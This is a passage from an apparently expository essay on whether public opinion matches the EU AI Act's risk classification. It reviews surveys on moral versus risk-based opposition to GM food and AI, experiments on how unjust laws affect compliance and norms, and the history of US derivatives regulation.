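R, B, D, U and A are the shares of people, from 0 to 1, who called the use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and damaging to accountability, respectively. For hiring without human review, the shares were 0.64, 0.45, 0.27, 0.51 and 0.68. The equation gives 2.72, and the observed value was 2.73.

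The equation can also suggest how much making a product safer would raise its acceptability. If nobody considered automated hiring risky and the other four shares stayed the same, the predicted score would rise to 3.77, still below the neutral score of 4. If people also stopped worrying about accountability, it would rise to 4.44, slightly on the acceptable side. The equation describes differences between uses at one moment, so it cannot show that a new rule would change opinion by these amounts. But it does suggest that people might still object to a product after its makers had made it much safer.

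A law that classifies purely by risk would leave out the other four qualities, but the AI Act is not quite so pure:

- **Benefit** has no place in the Act's definition of risk, though legislators considered it when they wrote exceptions.
- **Dishonesty** matters to the rules on disclosure and to the ban on manipulative practices.
- **Reduced accountability** is a concern behind human oversight and record-keeping, but these are mandatory only for high-risk systems.
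- **Unnaturalness** is missing altogether. In the equation it has the largest coefficient of the five.

Lawmakers may have good reason to ignore the objection that a use of AI is unnatural, since that feeling is a poor ground for banning what other people want to do. But they should not expect safety requirements to remove the objection.

The 91.4% refers to averages for each use, so it does not measure how well the qualities predict any one person's opinion. It may also be inflated, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, and someone who dislikes a use may call it dishonest for that reason. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of people who found a use acceptable with the views of those who did not, giving the two groups equal weight. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, slightly below the 50% target the researchers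 had set in advance.

Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which uses were risky, with a correlation of 0.69 between their ratings, and on which reduced accountability, at 0.66. For benefit the correlation was only 0.20. Disputes about a use of AI may therefore be less about how dangerous it is than about whether anyone benefits from it, a factor that the Act's definition of risk does not include.

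### How experts and the public weigh benefits

Experts also seem to differ from the public over benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. A revised version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026.

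Experts and the public also weighed risk and benefit differently. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), a summary of the published study, reports that benefit influenced the experts' overall verdict about three times as strongly as risk did. Members of the public also valued benefits, but risk lowered their verdicts much more.

Suppose a new version of a product adds two units of benefit and three units of risk. Someone who weighs benefit three times as heavily as risk will think it an improvement (3 × 2 − 3 = 3), while someone who weighs them equally will think it worse (2 − 3 = −1), even though they agree on every fact about the product. If experts and the public weigh benefit and risk differently in this way, better information will not be enough to reconcile them.

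Both the experts and the public considered criminal misuse of AI a serious danger and welcomed its use in medical diagnosis, but they disagreed more about its use in legal and political decisions. According to Petrova, the experts' ratings also varied more between scenarios, while the public rated nearly all of them closer to a general level of concern. This fits the small differences Lima and colleagues found between tiers.

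These experts are poor stand-ins for regulators. Most were researchers in Germany and the Netherlands, and the AI Act does not use a scheme that counts benefit three times as heavily as risk. Many scenarios were predictions, such as "AI creates many jobs", rather than products that a law could classify. The public data date from early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

Greater knowledge does not make the experts' weights the right ones either. In American surveys from 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally. Among adults in general, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Both groups could be right about themselves, since people who build AI for a living have more to gain from it than most.

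### Strength of feeling, behaviour and knowledge of the law

Ticking "banned" in a survey takes little effort and does not show how much a person cares. Kieslich and Lünich cite earlier German research in which most people did not consider AI especially important to how they voted. A politician could disregard a large but indifferent majority and lose few votes, while a small group that feels strongly may organise a campaign.

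Survey answers also do not reliably predict what people will do. In 2020, after cancelling school exams because of the pandemic, British authorities used an algorithm to help set results. Many students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the government abandoned the results after protests. In the 2026 survey, exam grading was one of the high-risk systems that most people wanted to regulate rather than ban. Answers to an abstract question about grading could not have predicted how students would react to losing a university place.

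Experience might make people more accepting instead. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had direct experience of a use usually considered it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. But people who already approve of a tool are more likely to try it, so these figures do not show that familiarity reduces opposition. Only surveys that follow the same people over time could separate the two effects. These surveys also leave out the behaviour that matters most to enforcement, such as whether an employee would report an employer for using prohibited software.

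Finally, respondents may not have known that they were disagreeing with a law. Lima and colleagues gave them the Act's definitions but did not tell them which tier each system belonged to, and the researchers made the comparison themselves. The study therefore does not show whether people would resent the Act's classification, accept it or change their minds on learning of it. In the biometric survey, those who had heard of the AI Act supported a ban more strongly, by 0.43 points on the five-point scale, but they may have followed the debate because they were already worried.

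Some people believe a thing should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits, a view researchers call consequence-insensitive opposition. So even a firm and informed wish for a ban may not be based on risk.

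## Survey evidence on whether opposition is moral or about risk

A regulator can answer a worry about risk by publishing test results, setting a safety standard or requiring human checks, but these measures don't address the objection that a product is wrong in itself. People who object on those grounds may want a ban, or a label that lets them avoid the product. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) uses the rejection of science and technology as an example of how moral convictions impair progress. This assumes the technology would have been progress, which the two sides often dispute.

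Surveys mainly measure moral objection by whether people stay opposed regardless of the consequences, which is called consequence-insensitive opposition. Psychologists have argued about this measure most in connection with genetically modified (GM) food, which the European Union restricts heavily and American shops sell widely.

### Genetically modified food

For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin conducted an online survey in June and July 2013 with a sample that matched the American population on age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this". The second was that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The other two, included as further signs of a moral rule, were that the amount makes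 no difference and that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Scott and colleagues call 366 of those opponents (71%) absolutists because they also agreed with the second statement. The other 149 opponents left room for evidence to change their minds. The exact wording mattered little, since 80% of participants gave the same answer to the last three statements.

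Scott and colleagues think moral opposition explains how people can hold strong opinions while knowing little. In another American survey, from 2013, 54% of respondents said they knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about biotechnology. People weighing costs and benefits should feel unsure when they know so little, but people applying a moral rule need not.

The researchers also proposed that disgust is one source of absolute opposition to GM food. Participants read stories, such as one about Mary, who eats tomatoes genetically modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Anger did not distinguish absolutists from other opponents once the researchers controlled for disgust. When the same people were asked about fishing that kills dolphins, the pattern reversed, and anger distinguished the absolutists.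 Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions on GM food after the researchers controlled for perceived risks and benefits, though much more weakly than perceived risk did (standardised coefficients of 0.12 and 0.55).

A follow-up, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), found the same kind of opposition in Europe. It used nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people. Among opponents of the food, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States were insensitive to consequences. These are shares of opponents, not of each country's population. Compared with other opponents, those who were insensitive to consequences considered the issue more important to them personally, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to take part in activism against it.

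### Is the objection really about harm?

The psychologists Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the 2013 data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that if absolutists ignored consequences, their support for restrictions should have little to do with how dangerous they think the food is. But perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support, with a coefficient of 0.56, while the coefficient for disgust was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions slightly better among absolutists than among other opponents, for whom the coefficient was 0.41.

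Gray and Schein call the absolutism in the survey "empty" because participants were predicting how they would feel in a world they could not imagine. They argue that nearly everyone would agree that the law should prohibit child prostitution however great its benefits. By the survey's standard, these people do not care about consequences, even though they object because of the harm to children. They agree with the statement because they cannot believe in the benefits. Opponents of GM food may likewise reject the survey's premise that the risks are minor. Gray and Schein could not find a single pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while acknowledging its benefits.

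Gray and Schein also reject the dolphin comparison. Only 7% of people supported killing dolphins, while 36% supported genetic engineering, so the anger may simply reflect that people consider killing dolphins worse. They concede that disgust best predicts which opponents describe themselves as absolutists. They have a stake in the dispute, since they developed a theory in which all moral judgment rests on perceived harm.

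Another team of psychologists accepted that many people give the absolutist answer but disputed the role of disgust. They argued that the original questionnaire measured many kinds of unpleasant feelings, and that people often say "disgusting" when they mean "bad". When the team measured disgust as nausea or a feeling of gagging, it had almost no correlation with attitudes to GM food. A tendency to feel "creeped out", which the team interprets as sensitivity to uncertain threats, predicted those attitudes better.

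In a later experiment with 922 people, the same team found that 46% opposed GM food and that 74% of those opponents chose the absolutist answer, much as in 2013. The team then varied how people could report their feelings. Of the absolutists who had to choose between anger and disgust, 73.3% chose disgust, but only 6.7% of those given twelve feelings to choose from picked "grossed out". Of those who wrote freely about what they were thinking, 4.3% used a word for disgust and 60% wrote only about harm and risk. Scott and Inbar objected to defining disgust by nausea, but a feeling that so few people mention seems unlikely to explain most absolute opposition.

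Doubts about disgust do not settle whether the opposition is moral, because people can believe in a moral rule without feeling disgust. Gray and Schein's regression does not settle it either, because moral objection could produce the high risk ratings rather than the other way round. Someone who thinks genetic engineering is wrong may also see it as dangerous, and Scott and colleagues point out that people who know little about a technology often judge its risks by their general feeling about it.

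### What would separate the two readings

A better test would change people's beliefs about the risks and measure whether their opposition changes too. People who object because of harm should stop wanting a ban once they are convinced that a product is safe and useful, while many who object on moral grounds should still want one.

Scott and colleagues tried something close to this in a pilot with 355 online workers, who rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor, either before or after answering the questions about prohibition. Of those who answered the questions first, 35% were absolutely opposed, compared with 29% of those who rated the arguments first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about ten points either way, so the arguments may have had a sizeable effect that the pilot did not detect. Opponents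 also found even the best arguments unpersuasive, so the pilot provides little evidence about people who accept that the food is safe and beneficial, and those are the people about whom the two readings differ.

Researchers can also examine the reasons people give. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked participants to explain their decisions about uses of AI in their own words, and annotators labeled the reasoning as cost-benefit (weighing possible outcomes) or rule-based (valuing an action in itself). This avoids asking anyone to imagine a world without risks. But people may give practical reasons for a moral objection because practical reasons are easier to defend. The 60% of absolutists who wrote only about harm and risk could therefore have objected on moral grounds or because of the risks.

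An opponent who knowingly pays more to avoid modified food gives better evidence of a firm rule than one who only states the rule in a survey. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who claimed to hold absolute values were willing to set them aside for a strong enough reason. Many absolutists also probably eat modified food, perhaps without knowing, because many packaged foods in the United States contain modified maize or soya.

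A regulator's safety report may fail to persuade opponents on either reading, since Gray and Schein accept that perceptions of harm can be mistaken and can resist evidence even when harm is people's only concern. But on their reading, a trusted source or a long safety record could eventually win opponents over, whereas on the moral reading these would persuade only those who had been weighing the risks.

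### Moral opposition to AI

Inbar also worked on the preprint *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked Americans similar questions about AI. They first measured moral language in headlines about AI from a large collection of American media published between 2018 and 2024, and found it about as common as in headlines about GM food and vaccines. Headlines show how journalists and editors present a subject, which may differ from how readers think about it.

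The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans in three studies. Outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44% across applications. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences or the amount of use, and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered four applications, found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of them: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI. Moral opposition therefore seems to vary with the application, even within one survey.

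People's answers about different applications nevertheless tended to go together. For example, someone who objected on principle to AI art was also more likely to object on principle to AI legal advice. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unobserved attitudes can account for the pattern in many answers. A single attitude fitted the answers best, and separate judgments about each product fitted them less well. The researchers interpret this attitude as a general moral sentiment about AI, but a general distrust of technology companies or a habit of agreeing with strongly worded statements could produce a similar pattern.

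This sentiment also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is stronger evidence than the food surveys, because participants who refused gave up a benefit. It still leaves some room for Gray and Schein's reading, since a person who distrusts AI might not believe it would help. Refusing to use AI also does not show that a person wants the law to ban it.

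### A moral minority and a majority judgment

No more than 44% of Americans in these surveys opposed even the least popular AI application outright, and the group who would oppose it whatever its benefits must be smaller. If, purely for illustration, 70% of those opponents would reject the application whatever its benefits, they would make up about 31% of the public (0.44 × 0.70). For an application that 6% opposed, the same proportion would come to about 4%. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht describes the people who moralise AI as a loud minority. Most participants opposed GM food in 2013, but even then absolutists made up only 46% of the sample.

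A mismatch, by contrast, depends on what most people would choose. A government that banned an AI application to satisfy a 31% minority that firmly opposed it might create a strict mismatch with everyone else. A majority can also reject a legal category without any moral objection. For example, many Americans see sports contracts as gambling but do not think gambling is wrong.

A minority may still have more political influence than its size suggests. The 2025 food survey found that opponents whose views did not depend on the consequences were more willing than others to engage in activism, so they may make up much of the organised backlash even when most people want only moderate rules. Officials who see the campaign but not the polls could then think that most people want a ban.

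The yes-or-no measure also misses weaker moral concerns. Someone who would allow an AI companion if it helped lonely people may still find it dishonest or unnatural. Eriksson and colleagues found that these qualities, among others, predict how acceptable Americans consider a use of AI.

### Principled opposition to autonomous weapons

People are likely to hold a moral rule against AI weapons that kill without human control. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested whether objections to such weapons extend to other military uses of AI. Between January and March 2026, they surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

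Participants rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the uses left progressively more to the machine. The average ratings from three of the countries show the pattern:

| Military use of AI | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
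| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The fully autonomous system received the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

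The same people also rated how far they agreed that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally wrong. Agreement with the first statement averaged 6.17 out of 7 in Germany, 6.12 in France and 6.13 in Britain. Many people must therefore have endorsed an absolute rule and then given a middling or favourable rating to a system that breaks it. Describing the weapon as a defence system may have softened their judgment, and more people skipped the question about the weapon than the one about the rule. Even so, the gap between the two ratings supports Gray and Schein's warning against taking people's claims to hold absolute moral rules at face value.

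Principled opposition barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02, compared with 0.63 for the belief that AI benefits society. For the fully autonomous weapon alone, its coefficient was −0.17, in an analysis the researchers added after seeing the main results. The moral objection thus seems real but mainly limited to autonomous weapons, and someone who holds it may readily accept AI that reads satellite images.

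Beliefs about risk did not explain opposition either, since people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, with a coefficient of 0.13. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. Showing these people that AI is safer might not raise their support.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the single moral attitude that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Respondents to the American surveys answered the same moral questions about each application, whereas the military survey tested whether views on a principle specific to weapons predicted views on other uses. In the military survey, the objection to machines that kill did not extend to other uses, but general attitudes did, since belief in AI's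 benefits was the best predictor of support even for the autonomous weapon.

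## Experiments on disagreement with the law and on the law's effect on opinion

Survey respondents who reject the AI Act's categories may not know that they are disagreeing with a law. In experiments, researchers can tell people what the law does and see how they react, though most of these experiments have been about criminal law. People who learn that the law conflicts with their sense of justice might become less willing to obey it or help enforce it. They might also shift their views towards the law and find conduct more acceptable because it is legal.

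### Learning about unjust sentences

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, tested the moral credibility account with seven real criminal cases. In one, a court sentenced someone to eight years in prison for importing seafood in plastic rather than cardboard containers without knowing this was illegal. In another, a serial rapist avoided jail because he was a diplomat's son. Participants chose a sentence for each case and then saw the real one. They then imagined that all seven sentences came from a single justice system and said how they would behave under it.

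In the first experiment, 59 people answered eight questions before and after reading the cases, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Their average answer fell from 6.22 to 5.28. But answering the same questions twice may have helped people guess the expected result, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 207 people who answered only once. The researchers randomly chose 108 of them to read the seven cases above, and the other 99 read seven cases with sentences that most people would find roughly right.

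| Statement | After roughly fair sentences | After unfair sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A life sentence means the crime was terrible | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| If posting false comments online is a crime, it must be wrong | 5.38 | 5.59 |
| A long sentence for a tax manoeuvre means it is wrong | 5.16 | 4.34 |
| I would report someone who took an arrowhead from a historic site | 5.65 | 4.95 |
| I would take a gun I found to the police | 5.40 | 4.32 |
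| I would report a neighbour who kept too many dogs | 4.75 | 4.43 |
| I would go back and pay a petrol bill I had forgotten | 6.63 | 5.63 |
| I would go back and pay a restaurant bill I had forgotten | 6.47 | 5.84 |

The average gap was 0.70 points. The differences were statistically significant on six of the eight questions, all except those about online comments and dogs. Keeping too many dogs is the breach most similar to breaking an AI rule, because it violates a regulation without an obvious victim. Even people who had read about fair sentences were slightly reluctant to report it.

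The design probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers asked four other similar questions, found no change in the answers and did not discuss them further. They also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. Five of the seven sentences were much harsher than participants wanted and two were much more lenient, so the results cannot separate the effect of overly harsh sentences from that of overly lenient ones.

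A third study used a telephone survey of Americans from 2000. Robinson and colleagues selected 141 respondents who had recently been jurors or witnesses in a criminal case, or who lived with someone who had. Those who thought their local courts handled criminal cases well were more likely to say they would go to court over a similar future dispute. The correlation was 0.28, so opinions of the courts accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness to use them. The link remained after controlling for age, income and other characteristics. But respondents may have been thinking of whether the courts' procedures were fair, in which case the result would support Tyler's account of legitimacy as much as Robinson's.

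### Spillover to unrelated laws

If one bad law damages respect for law in general, an unpopular AI classification could weaken compliance with other laws, such as data protection rules. Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005) tested this idea with 98 American students, who read six newspaper stories in what they believed was a study of journalism. Three stories were about laws, such as one that lets the government seize property connected with crime. Some students read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and others read versions that stressed their threat to civil liberties.

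A different experimenter then asked the students, as if for a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight minor offences. Those who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to offend overall, by 0.41 standard deviations. A randomly chosen student from this group would score higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. Copying software was the only offence for which the difference was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

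Nadler's next experiment measured a decision instead of a prediction. She showed 228 students a report about a real man who walked away while his friend attacked a young girl. The friend then killed her. Some students read that the man who walked away went to prison for a year, and others read that he went unpunished. The students then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping trolley. Because it was his third felony, he would receive a life sentence if convicted. To acquit him, they had to ignore the judge's instructions.

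Overall, the two groups acquitted him at similar rates. Women acquitted more often after reading about the unpunished man, as Nadler expected, but men acquitted less often. She suggested that men who had read about a punished crime against a girl felt freer to bend the rules, but she developed this explanation after seeing the results.

In a later online version, more people acquitted the thief after reading about the injustice. Robinson and colleagues note that these participants also rated him less guilty, so they may have changed their idea of guilt without meaning to defy the law.

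### Weaker effects in later studies

The main critics of this research, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin and his co-author Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, object in *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013) that Robinson's cases were extreme and that participants read seven of them at once. Few people learn about the law that way. In their own studies, they first asked 530 people what the maximum sentence was for 17 crimes and what it should be. The gap between the two answers correlated only weakly with willingness to break the law (0.10 in one group and 0.22 in another). Very few participants knew the real sentences.

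They then ran two experiments closer to Robinson's method, with 236 and 289 people. Some participants read about punishments close to those earlier participants had chosen, and others read about punishments that were far too harsh or too lenient. One punishment in the second experiment was twenty years for stealing a T-shirt. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the groups in willingness to break the law or to cooperate with the authorities. By a rough calculation, experiments of this size have a 70% to 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Nadler's, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

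In the experiment with the twenty-year sentence, people who saw unfair sentences were, if anything, slightly less inclined to offend. They averaged 17.6 or 19.5 on a 100-point scale, depending on the version, while those who saw fair sentences averaged 21.2. In the group that averaged 17.6, the people whose preferred sentences differed most from the real ones were the least willing to break the law. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein suggest that these people feared what a court that gave such sentences might do to them.

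The final study on compliance tested how long any effect lasts. It gave Nadler's stories and questionnaire to 193 law students. About half answered immediately, and the others answered seven to ten days later. Higher scores mean more willingness to break the law.

| What the students had read | Asked at once | Asked 7 to 10 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Stories about harsh laws | 38.8 | 36.6 |
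| A story about a wrongdoer who went unpunished | 37.9 | 35.2 |

Both kinds of injustice had a small effect at first, so excessive leniency may matter as well as excessive harshness. After a week or so, neither group differed significantly from students who had read nothing. The groups tested after the delay had only 22 to 35 students each, so a slight lasting effect remains possible. The theory also concerns a legal system that repeatedly acts unjustly, which is hard to test with a single set of stories.

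Robinson (2014), in *Empirical desert, individual prevention, and limiting retributivism*, replied that these studies confirm his theory. Some of the results do support it, including the weak correlations and the immediate effect on the law students, but the two experiments with unfair sentences are harder to reconcile with it. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Robinson wants punishment to follow the public's sense of justice and Slobogin wants it to focus more on preventing further crime.

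Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found that no single punishment could satisfy everyone. Between 75% and 94% of participants agreed which of two offenders deserved more punishment. But when they chose a punishment for the death of a baby in a car, about 95% of answers fell between two weeks in prison and execution. If disagreement with a punishment greatly reduced compliance, almost any punishment would do harm. The public might likewise agree that one AI system is worse than another and still disagree widely about how strictly the law should treat either.

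### What people say and what they do

Most of these results are people's predictions about themselves. Robinson and colleagues argue that specific questions, such as whether someone would return to pay a particular bill, predict behaviour better than general ones. But participants also had to imagine living under an invented justice system, which raises much the same problem Gray and Schein identified in surveys about GM food.

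Robinson and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Mullen and Nadler observed behaviour directly. A week after giving their views on abortion, 137 students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. Some read that the jury convicted the doctor, and others read that it acquitted. The researchers had lent the students pens marked with invisible ink, so they could tell who kept one. Strongly pro-choice students who read about a conviction kept their pens much more often than other students.

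Stealing a pen is trivial, and some of these students may have forgotten it because they were upset. Still, the experiment suggests that a decision affects people most when it conflicts with a strong moral conviction. If so, classifying a use of AI might have little effect on most people's behaviour but a noticeable effect on the minority who oppose that use on principle.

A 1988 American survey about tax provides a more realistic case. People who believed the tax authority had made a friend, neighbour or colleague pay too much were more likely to say they would cheat on their own taxes. Nadler warns that the causation may run the other way, because people who plan to cheat have a reason to call the authority unfair.

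Robinson and Holcomb (2022), in *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility*, argue that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920, reduced compliance with laws unrelated to alcohol. Their other historical examples include orders to wear masks during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In Tucson, Arizona, many people ignored the order despite widespread arrests.

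War, poverty and disease could also have raised crime in these periods. Robinson and Holcomb chose cases in which things went wrong, and a fair test would include unpopular laws that caused little trouble. The history is better evidence that people disobey the disputed rule itself. Jacob's survey of Evanston also supports this, since 62.3% of those who agreed with the speed limit said they kept to it, compared with 9.8% of those who thought it wrong.

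The evidence suggests that people often break the particular rule they reject, while any effect on their compliance with other laws seems small and may fade within days. A lasting effect is possible, since tax evasion in Britain stayed high for years after the poll tax was repealed. But the poll tax cost people money every year, whereas participants in the experiments lost nothing.

### Does legality make conduct seem more acceptable?

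Legislators often act after opinion has moved, so it is hard to tell whether laws change moral opinion or follow it. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) avoids this problem by using laws with exact limits. Where the legal limit for drivers is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, for example, driving at 0.081% is illegal but barely more dangerous than driving at 0.079%. If people consider it much worse, the law is the likely reason.

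The researchers described conduct just above or just below a legal limit to about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, and asked how socially appropriate it was. Participants earned money for matching other people's answers, so the results measure what people think society approves of, which may differ from their own view.

The 2021 version of *Law and Norms*, which covered Britain and China, reports that approval dropped sharply at three legal limits: the age of consent, the minimum age for buying alcohol, and the amount of cash a traveller may bring into a country undeclared. The limits for drink driving and speeding had little or no effect. People seemed to judge a breach more severely when they thought it was deliberate and when the authorities could detect it. Approval did not drop at invented limits with no legal force. A follow-up online study of about 4,000 people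 by Goerges, Lane and colleagues again found that laws affect norms, with little difference by gender or race.

This is good evidence that breaking the law makes conduct look worse, but weaker evidence that permission makes conduct look better. The method measures only the gap in approval between the two sides of a legal limit. Without a comparison group that has no law, it cannot show whether the law lowered approval on the illegal side or raised it on the legal side. This limits what it can show about a permissive mismatch, where the question is whether permission raises approval.

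Lane and colleagues also cite research on real behaviour. When four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, turnout fell, even though the fine for not voting had been less than a dollar in most cases. In the United States, one state's seatbelt law also affected behaviour in neighbouring states, where it did not apply. Something other than the penalty influenced people in both cases, but neither study measured whether people's views of what was acceptable had changed.

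Tankard and Paluck (2017) measured personal opinions and perceived norms around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. In an experiment before the ruling, people who read that a favourable decision was likely became more supportive of same-sex marriage and also thought that other Americans were more supportive.

Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. Participants came to believe that Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change. Lane and colleagues caution that such studies cannot easily separate the effect of a legal change from the effects of other events at the same time, such as heavy media coverage.

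If a ruling changes what people think others believe but not what they believe themselves, an unpopular classification could discourage open criticism without changing anyone's mind. Someone who dislikes sports betting on a financial exchange may stop objecting once the law makes it seem normal. Polls of personal opinion would show no change, and open opposition could quickly return if a scandal showed people how many others shared their view.

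### Labels on AI systems

A label on an AI system could affect opinion by telling users that an authority has examined it. In a 2023 study of certification labels for AI, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. In the survey, a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels did more to ease worries about privacy than about how well the system worked.

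This only partly supports the idea that approval can make a product more acceptable. A certification label is favorable, whereas the AI Act's "high-risk" label is a warning. People may also trust a system more and still think employers or courts should not use it.

A direct test would be to describe the same system to everyone, tell a random half which tier of the Act it belongs to, and ask both groups how the law should treat it. If learning the tier influenced opinion, the informed group's answers would be closer to the law than the other group's. Asking both groups again after a few weeks would show whether the effect lasted longer than it did among Slobogin's students.

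### From individuals to companies

AI rules mostly bind firms, but nearly all the participants in these studies answered as individuals. A company has lawyers who know the rule and can estimate the fine, so its compliance probably depends less on whether anyone thinks the rule is just. Moral credibility could still matter through staff, who decide whether to follow a tedious procedure or report a colleague who ignores it. But one of the weakest effects Robinson and colleagues found was on reporting a breach of a regulation.

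Fear of the regulator may matter more to companies. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people who had read about unjust sentences were less willing to return and pay a forgotten bill because they feared an unfair penalty. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein suggest that fear also made some people less willing to offend. AI companies might then commit fewer deliberate violations under a regulator with a reputation for arbitrary punishment, but they might also admit fewer mistakes. Fewer admissions would be a serious loss where the law relies on companies to assess themselves and report incidents.

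The research on norms applies best to outright bans. Lane and colleagues compared legal conduct with illegal conduct, and the AI Act makes that distinction only for its prohibited practices. Most of its other distinctions are between systems that are all legal, and few customers know how a given product is classified. But a company that sells a prohibited system is likely to look as though it broke the law on purpose, and people seem to judge deliberate breaches most harshly.

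## Derivatives: from illegal wagers to federally regulated sports contracts

Experiments on unpopular laws follow people for a few weeks at most, but Americans have argued for more than 140 years over which financial contracts are really bets. The history of derivatives therefore shows how a classification changes over a much longer period, and who resists the change.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The oldest common type, the futures contract, fixes a price now for goods that change hands later. A miller who will need wheat in December can buy futures to protect against a price rise, which is called hedging. A speculator with no use for wheat can buy the same contract hoping to profit. Since the wording is the same, nobody can tell commerce from gambling by reading the contract.

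### Bucket shops and the grain exchange

Nineteenth-century American courts decided whether a deal was a wager by looking at what the parties intended. In *Irwin v. Williar* (1884), the Supreme Court treated a deal as a void wager if both sides planned only to settle the difference in price, without delivering any goods. This rule threatened the Chicago Board of Trade, the country's main grain exchange, where most trades ended without anyone handing over grain. Many farmers already saw the exchange as a place where outsiders gambled on their crops. In 1892 and 1893, both houses of Congress passed versions of a bill to tax most futures trading out of existence, but never agreed on a final text.

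Bucket shops made the exchange harder to defend. Their customers bet small sums on prices telegraphed from the exchange. A customer might put down $10 on 1,000 bushels of wheat. If the price rose by two cents a bushel, the shop paid $20, and if it fell by one cent, the shop kept the $10. Nobody bought any wheat, and the shop gained whatever its customers lost.

The Board of Trade tried to cut bucket shops off from its prices, and sued the Christie Grain and Stock Company, which had obtained the prices without permission. Christie replied that the Board was running a bucket shop itself, since at least three-quarters of the deals in its grain pit involved no delivery of grain. In *Board of Trade v. Christie* (1905), the Supreme Court sided with the Board. Justice Holmes held that cancelling a purchase against a sale was legally equivalent to delivering the grain, and that hedging gave the market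 a serious business purpose. He called speculation by competent people "the self-adjustment of society to the probable".

After this ruling, the setting of a trade mattered more than a trader's motive. Congress took a similar approach when it confined grain futures to federally licensed exchanges from 1922. In 1974 it created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with exclusive authority over futures trading.

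### Onions, swaps and a market in attacks

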